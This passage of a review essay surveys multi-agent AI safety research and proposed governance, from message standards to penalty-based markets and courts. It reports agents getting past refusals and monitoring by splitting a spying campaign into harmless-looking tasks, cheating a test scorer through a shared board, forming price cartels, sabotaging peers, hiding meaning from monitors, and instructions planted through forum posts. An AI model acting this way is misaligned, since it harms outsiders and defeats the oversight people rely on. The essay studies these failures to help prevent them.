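Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), argues that making sure every agent is safe when tested alone is not enough to prevent such incidents, because many safety properties do not carry over from individual agents to a group. For example, each agent may accept correction from people while the group as a whole resists it. A group may also have dangerous abilities that none of its members has.

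A burglar could ask one shop's agent to confirm a customer's delivery address and another shop's agent which day that customer will be away. Either answer might be harmless alone, but with both, the burglar knows where and when to break in. Someone who checks each agent's conversation separately may find nothing wrong.

In Anderson's clearest real case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. This got the work past both the agents' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Shen and colleagues' finding that teams of agents can behave less ethically than single agents also supports Anderson's argument.

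The Hugging Face incident supports it less directly, because the agents were not clearly safe to begin with. Anderson acknowledges that agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' messages may have given them an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway. Anderson leaves open how strongly bad behaviour spread between agents. Researchers could measure this by giving the same agents the same tasks and opportunities, with and without access to the board.

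It is also unclear how much working as a group added to the agents' abilities, since communication within the same directories produced no clear gain in Anthropic's search for security flaws. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, because many agents can act before defenders respond and one agent can use another's discovery to decide what to look for. Anthropic likewise predicts that specialised, coordinated agents will eventually do better than uncoordinated search.

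#### Failures that happen together

Anderson also argues that agents may go wrong at the same time without sharing a secret long-term goal. One agent can pass a harmful idea to others, or something in a shared workspace can affect all the agents that read it. Evidence that a model has no consistent harmful goal would offer little protection against this. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably one from a different family. METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard this can be in practice.

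Evidence on how easily such ideas spread is limited. Anderson cites an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which the risk was easy to reduce, but suspects that researchers may find it hard to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real group.

#### Do groups become more ambitious?

Anderson's most speculative claim is that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others. Ambitious goals may also spread further within a group because the agents that hold them seek more influence. When people or accidents break up groups, the most persistent groups are the most likely to re-form.

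The incident gives mixed support, as Anderson says. Agents looked for help when they were stuck and rebuilt the board after losing it, but they kept to the modest goal of passing their test. Some pursued credentials and access that might be useful to the whole group, but mostly because they hoped these would help with the scorer.

#### The trouble with resisting other agents

Training agents to ignore one another may create other problems. An agent that sticks to its own task is harder for its peers to recruit, but it may also be harder for people to correct and more likely to fight agents with different instructions, as in Anthropic's program-rewriting experiment. Anderson points out that Claude formed illegal cartels in a simulated business after training that included resistance to hostile agents. When Anthropic left out this training and some business training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour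 disappeared. This is better evidence that training can affect how agents treat one another than anything in the Hugging Face records, because Anthropic changed the training and saw the behaviour change. But Anthropic removed both kinds of training together, so it is unclear which one was responsible.

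## Protocols and institutions proposed for groups of agents

Anthropic could change how its agents treated one another because it trained all of them. Agents from different companies have no common trainer, and often no one can appoint a team lead or make every agent read its messages before acting. Proposals for such agents range from message formats, which are already in commercial use, to courts for disputes between agents, which are still only ideas.

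### What message standards cover

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2024) connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A, 2025) connects it to other agents, including those of other companies. Suppose a van breaks down and one shop's agent asks a courier company's agent to deliver a parcel:

1. The shop's agent fetches the courier's "agent card", a file that lists what the courier's agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
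2. The shop's agent sends a message asking for delivery to 14 Mill Lane by five o'clock.
3. The courier's agent opens a task, gives it a number and marks it as in progress.
4. The courier's agent now needs a driver, and for this it uses MCP. Its software has already obtained a list of tools from the company's dispatch system, with a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. The agent picks the tool that finds drivers and supplies the postcode and time, and the dispatch system returns a name.
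5. The parcel's weight is missing, so the courier's agent marks the task as needing input. The shop's agent replies under the same task number.
6. The courier's agent marks the task as completed and attaches a booking confirmation.

The two companies did not have to write special software for each other, and the shop's agent can always tell whether the task is in progress, waiting or finished. But the standards do not define what the request means, so the shop may expect the parcel to arrive by five while the courier only intends to collect it by then. The standards also cannot enforce the courier's promise or show whether it kept earlier ones. They do not give the two agents a common goal, so the courier's agent may offer the most profitable service when a cheaper one would be enough.

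*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, gives an example of two agents interpreting the same message differently. A buyer's agent sends a correctly formatted order for coffee, with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. It means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July.

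A fixed format exposes missing information better than plain text does. In another of their examples, an employee asks for a flight to Sydney without saying where from. If one agent passes the request on as plain text, the booking agent may assume the employee is an executive leaving from head office. If the first agent has to fill in a form instead, the departure airport field stays empty, and the booking agent can stop and ask.

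### Cooperation without a fixed format

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Collaboration Gap* that nobody can define a fixed protocol in advance for every situation, or force agents with different owners to use one. They therefore tested how well agents cooperate when they have to work out for themselves how to communicate.

Two agents had to find a route through a six-by-six maze. Each had a copy of the map with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk for up to 50 turns, and both had to agree on every move. Their instructions included a phrase for ending the conversation but nothing about how to describe the maze. Another model then extracted the agreed route, and a program checked it under many coordinate systems so that an unusual notation would not count as a mistake.

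If the shortest route has *a* steps and the agents' last valid position is *b* steps from the goal, their score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, and one that ends farther from the goal than it started scores below zero.

For comparison, single agents attempted mazes with either the complete map or both half-maps. An agent with both half-maps is the coordinator in this task. Half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze with the complete map. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. But nearly all of them did worse still when two copies of the model each had one half, so difficulty in combining the maps does not explain the whole loss. The drop was especially large for some small models made by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

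In one conversation, two Grok 3 agents agreed to move into a wall because they wrote coordinates in different orders. The cell to the right of the start was open, and the cell below the start was a wall. The first agent gave the row before the column, so it called the open cell (1,2), while the second gave the column first, so it reported a wall at (1,2). The first agent concluded that the open cell was blocked, and both agreed to move down. They had no reason to notice the mismatch, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) have the same coordinates in both systems.

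When the two agents ran on different models, the result depended heavily on which one began. Davidson and colleagues used this in a method they call relay inference, in which a stronger model takes part in the first two to eight turns and then hands its side of the conversation to a weaker one. The method closed much of the gap. A company could do this without the other side's consent by using its expensive model for the opening and a cheaper one for the rest.

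The opening may matter because it settles how the agents will describe the maze. But the stronger model may also have chosen some of the first moves, which would leave the weaker model with an easier maze. The agents had the same goal and no reason to lie, so the experiment shows that agents can fail to cooperate even when trust is not an issue. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

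### A market with published rules and penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether penalties can stop agents from colluding. Two agents each ran a firm and repeatedly chose how much to make of each of two products. The more of a product they made in total, the lower its price. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could divide the market by each making mostly a different product, which would give each firm a near-monopoly.

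The researchers measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. An even split between two firms gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.82, and a monopoly gives 1. They compared this with the value expected if firms with the same costs competed. They also measured how far each firm specialised in one product, and combined the two measures into a collusion score from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). If competition would have led to an even split, a firm with about 95% of a product's market is enough for a score of 4.

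#### One violation, step by step

The rules are written as a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in (active, warning, fined, credited and suspended) and the permitted moves between them. One program looks for signs of collusion in the public market data. Another applies the penalties and can make only the moves listed in the file. Neither program uses a language model.

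Suppose firm 1 now makes almost all of product A and firm 2 almost all of product B. The first program detects this and opens a case under the rule that firms must choose their quantities independently. The second moves both firms from active to warning status and records the evidence in a log that nobody can alter. In the next round, each agent's prompt includes a notice that the agent is under review and advice to make more of both products.

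The program first issues a warning, which carries no fine. If the firms carry on, it fines them 35% of a round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. For a firm making $1,600 a round, the fines would be $560, $1,200 and $1,600. A firm that improves for two rounds can earn a credit that lowers its fine by one level. The credit applies only if concentration is no higher than 0.65, which means neither firm has more than about 77% of a product. The final penalty is suspension, which stops a firm from producing anything for several rounds.

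The penalties are meant to make collusion unprofitable even for an agent that does not care about the rules. This requires

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi$$

where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion per round, *p* is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and *S* is the expected loss if it does. If collusion earns an extra $300 and leads to a penalty half the time, the loss has to be at least $600.

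#### Results

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the graph with an ungoverned market and with a written prohibition, running each condition 90 times. The prohibition told agents not to collude, divide the market or restrict output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them, but breaking it had no consequences.

| Rules | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
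|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% | $79,829 |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% | $76,711 |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% | $66,815 |

Compared with the prohibition alone, the graph lowered the average score by 1.20 points and cut severe collusion by almost 39 percentage points. It lowered the score for all six combinations of models. The prohibition had inconsistent effects. It reduced the score of Grok 4 Fast pairs from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised the score of GPT-5 Mini pairs from 2.93 to 3.60.

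The program took action against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 governed runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total, so the rules did not work simply by deterring collusion from the start. One GPT-5 Mini firm had paid more than $3,000 by round 25.

This is the strongest evidence for any institution proposed so far, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers judged success by the same kind of market data that triggered the penalties, so firms could avoid penalties by making some of each product while still producing little enough to keep prices high. Lower profits suggest that they did not fully manage this, but the fines themselves account for part of the fall. Second, the governed agents got specific advice in every round, while the prohibition was a fixed text, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

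The market was also unusually easy to police because it had only two firms, and the program could monitor everything they produced and take their money. Shops whose agents share a booking sheet would first have to agree on who would have these powers.

### The case for reputation and courts

General suspicion would help agents against a lying source, but it would also make them ignore a lone agent with important information. Anthropic points out that human societies handle this problem through institutions rather than by making each person a better judge of truth. People who deceive others risk their reputations. Courts give less weight to witnesses with something to gain, but they also protect a lone witness. Agents currently lack both reputations and courts.

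Anthropic also suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, such as not flooding a job queue. It expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions, motives and willingness to collaborate, and it did not test whether a forum would prevent flooding. The agents that built poor fantasy games already had a shared forum, so a forum is not enough for every task.

Bariach and Law (2026) use a story in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* to explain why good agents may need such institutions. A hundred fishing boats hear that whales are in the area, and ninety turn back. The other ten return with a full catch, so next time fewer boats may turn back. Bariach and Law argue that well-behaved agents will face the same pressure from less scrupulous ones. They want developers to put as much effort into the conditions under which agents meet as into the behaviour of each model. Willis's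 simulation, in which users copied whoever earned more, supports the concern but did not test the institutions that might help.

#### Who has the reputation?

A reputation is useful only if it belongs to something that lasts. A courier company's agent may have a record of 500 punctual deliveries, but the company can switch it to a cheaper model overnight, which makes the record a poor guide to how the agent will behave. A company whose agent has cheated can also register a new one with a clean record. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek argue in *Dissociative Identity* (2026) that language model agents lack the grounding that reputation mechanisms need.

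Attaching the record to the company might solve part of this problem, because a company is harder to replace than an agent. Reid and colleagues say that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions. But a company with a good record can still deploy a bad model. In CoopEval, reputation increased cooperation much less than contracts did, even with stable identities and accurate records.

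#### Who makes the rules?

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large market between agents to emerge by accident and to be closely connected to the human economy. They prefer that people design such markets deliberately, and they consider auctions as a fair way to allocate resources. For example, the four shops' agents could bid for the vans with equal budgets of points. A shop would save its points for days with urgent orders, but a shop with points to spare could overstate its needs.

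In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026), a co-author of the naming-game experiments, worries about who will control these rules and expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli recommends dividing powers between institutions, as markets do, and asks whether someone harmed by many agents' combined actions can reach a person with the authority to correct the result. Neither Baronchelli nor Bariach and Law report a trial of such institutions.

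### Which controls are within reach

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs the agents:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, and can set permissions or stop the whole system.
- Under federated governance, several organisations follow a common agreement, as airlines do when they fly between countries. None of them can change another's agents.
- In open environments, agents meet without a common authority and depend on voluntary standards and public infrastructure.

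The shops would be in the second group if they signed an agreement about the vans. A company can also leave the first group without noticing. If it builds an agent to serve people and a customer uses an agent to contact it, the company no longer controls every agent in the conversation.

Reid and colleagues then list controls and who could apply them. The table shows some of these controls for organisations with a common agreement, along with evidence from experiments with language models.

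| Control | Who would apply it | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common message formats | The shared platform | Yes, in commercial use |
| Agreed definitions of terms | The parties to the agreement | Proposal |
| Reputation records | The shared platform | Yes, in small games, with a modest gain |
| Binding commitments | The shared platform | Yes, in small games, with a large gain |
| Communication only through monitored channels | The shared platform | Partly; agents without private channels still matched prices |
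| Human approval for large or irreversible deals | Each agent's owner | Proposal for such groups |
| Arbitrators and cancellation periods | The parties to the agreement | Proposal |

An organisation can use the framework to find out whose help a control requires. For example, a shop can require its own approval for expensive bookings, but it cannot create a reputation system alone. The report does not measure how well the controls work and leaves each organisation to decide which are worth adopting.

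Practical experience is also limited. In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely built systems in which agents coordinated by design. Agents more often interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars or code.

### When coordination helps the wrong people

The main objection to all these proposals is that they can help agents collude. Sellers that want to keep prices high need to understand one another, know which rivals kept earlier agreements and punish those that did not. A common message format, a reputation system and binding contracts would help them do all three. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also relied on a shared board and conventions for dividing up work.

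Shared institutions can also make agents fail together. If all four shops' agents rely on one reputation service and it wrongly lists the courier as unreliable, all four lose their backup on the same day. A shared forum lets an attacker reach many agents at once. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in agents that read Moltbook posts.

#### Visible channels

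A monitor that reads agents' messages could catch an explicit agreement on minimum prices, like the one Anthropic's agents made in private, but it would miss collusion that needs no messages, such as matching prices through public listings. The governance graph relies on what firms produce rather than on messages, which is why it worked in a market where the agents could not talk.

Agents may also learn to hide what they mean, especially if training rewards them for passing the monitor's checks. Reid and colleagues therefore advise against using the monitor's scores in training. They also suggest having a program rephrase every message, which removes many but not all hidden signals.

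Openness can even help a cartel. In Keppo's experiment, prices were closer to the competitive level when one seller knew less about its rival. Perhaps a regulator could see everything while competitors saw only delayed or combined figures, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

#### Mixed models

Using different models is the easiest of the replies to test, and the results are not encouraging. In Bracale Syrnikov's ungoverned markets, mixed-model pairs averaged collusion scores of 2.93 to 3.60, compared with 2.80 to 3.20 for same-model pairs. Lee also found no significant difference overall.

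Mixing models should help more against shared mistakes, but models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer. A company may not know whether the agents it deals with run on the same model as its own agents, and Reid and colleagues note that it cannot find out unless the shared agreement requires disclosure.

#### Limits on authority

An agent that can spend only €50 without approval can do limited harm, whether it is colluding, mistaken or under an attacker's control. Such limits are therefore useful when nobody can predict how a group will fail. They are less useful against price-fixing, because a seller's agent needs the authority to set prices to do its job. They can also fail to prevent harm that agents cause together, as in the example of the burglar who questions two shops' agents. Nobody has yet measured how much such limits reduce collusion in groups of language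 model agents.

#### Human arbitration

Agents in conflict have sometimes asked for a person to intervene, as some of Anthropic's agents did after sabotaging one another's work. An arbitrator could settle such disputes and cancel agreements that harm outsiders, but this proposal is also untested, and arbitration first requires someone who can be held responsible. Lepore's *Is A.I. Above the Law?* (2026) observes that the Hugging Face attack would probably have been a felony if people had carried it out, and that the legal system is not ready for machines that act on their own.

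People must also notice that they have grounds to complain. Baronchelli describes a week-long market in which Anthropic's agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. In some runs, people had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. Those with the stronger model got better prices. In two simulated runs, for example, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with the weaker agent, who could not see what price a better one would have got, rated their deals as almost equally fair.

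Arbitration is also slow. Baronchelli recalls two booksellers whose pricing programs kept reacting to each other in 2011 until a biology textbook cost more than $23 million. A cancellation period would let an arbitrator undo a sale at that price, but it would not help a shop whose flowers arrived a day late for a funeral because two agents were in a dispute over a van.
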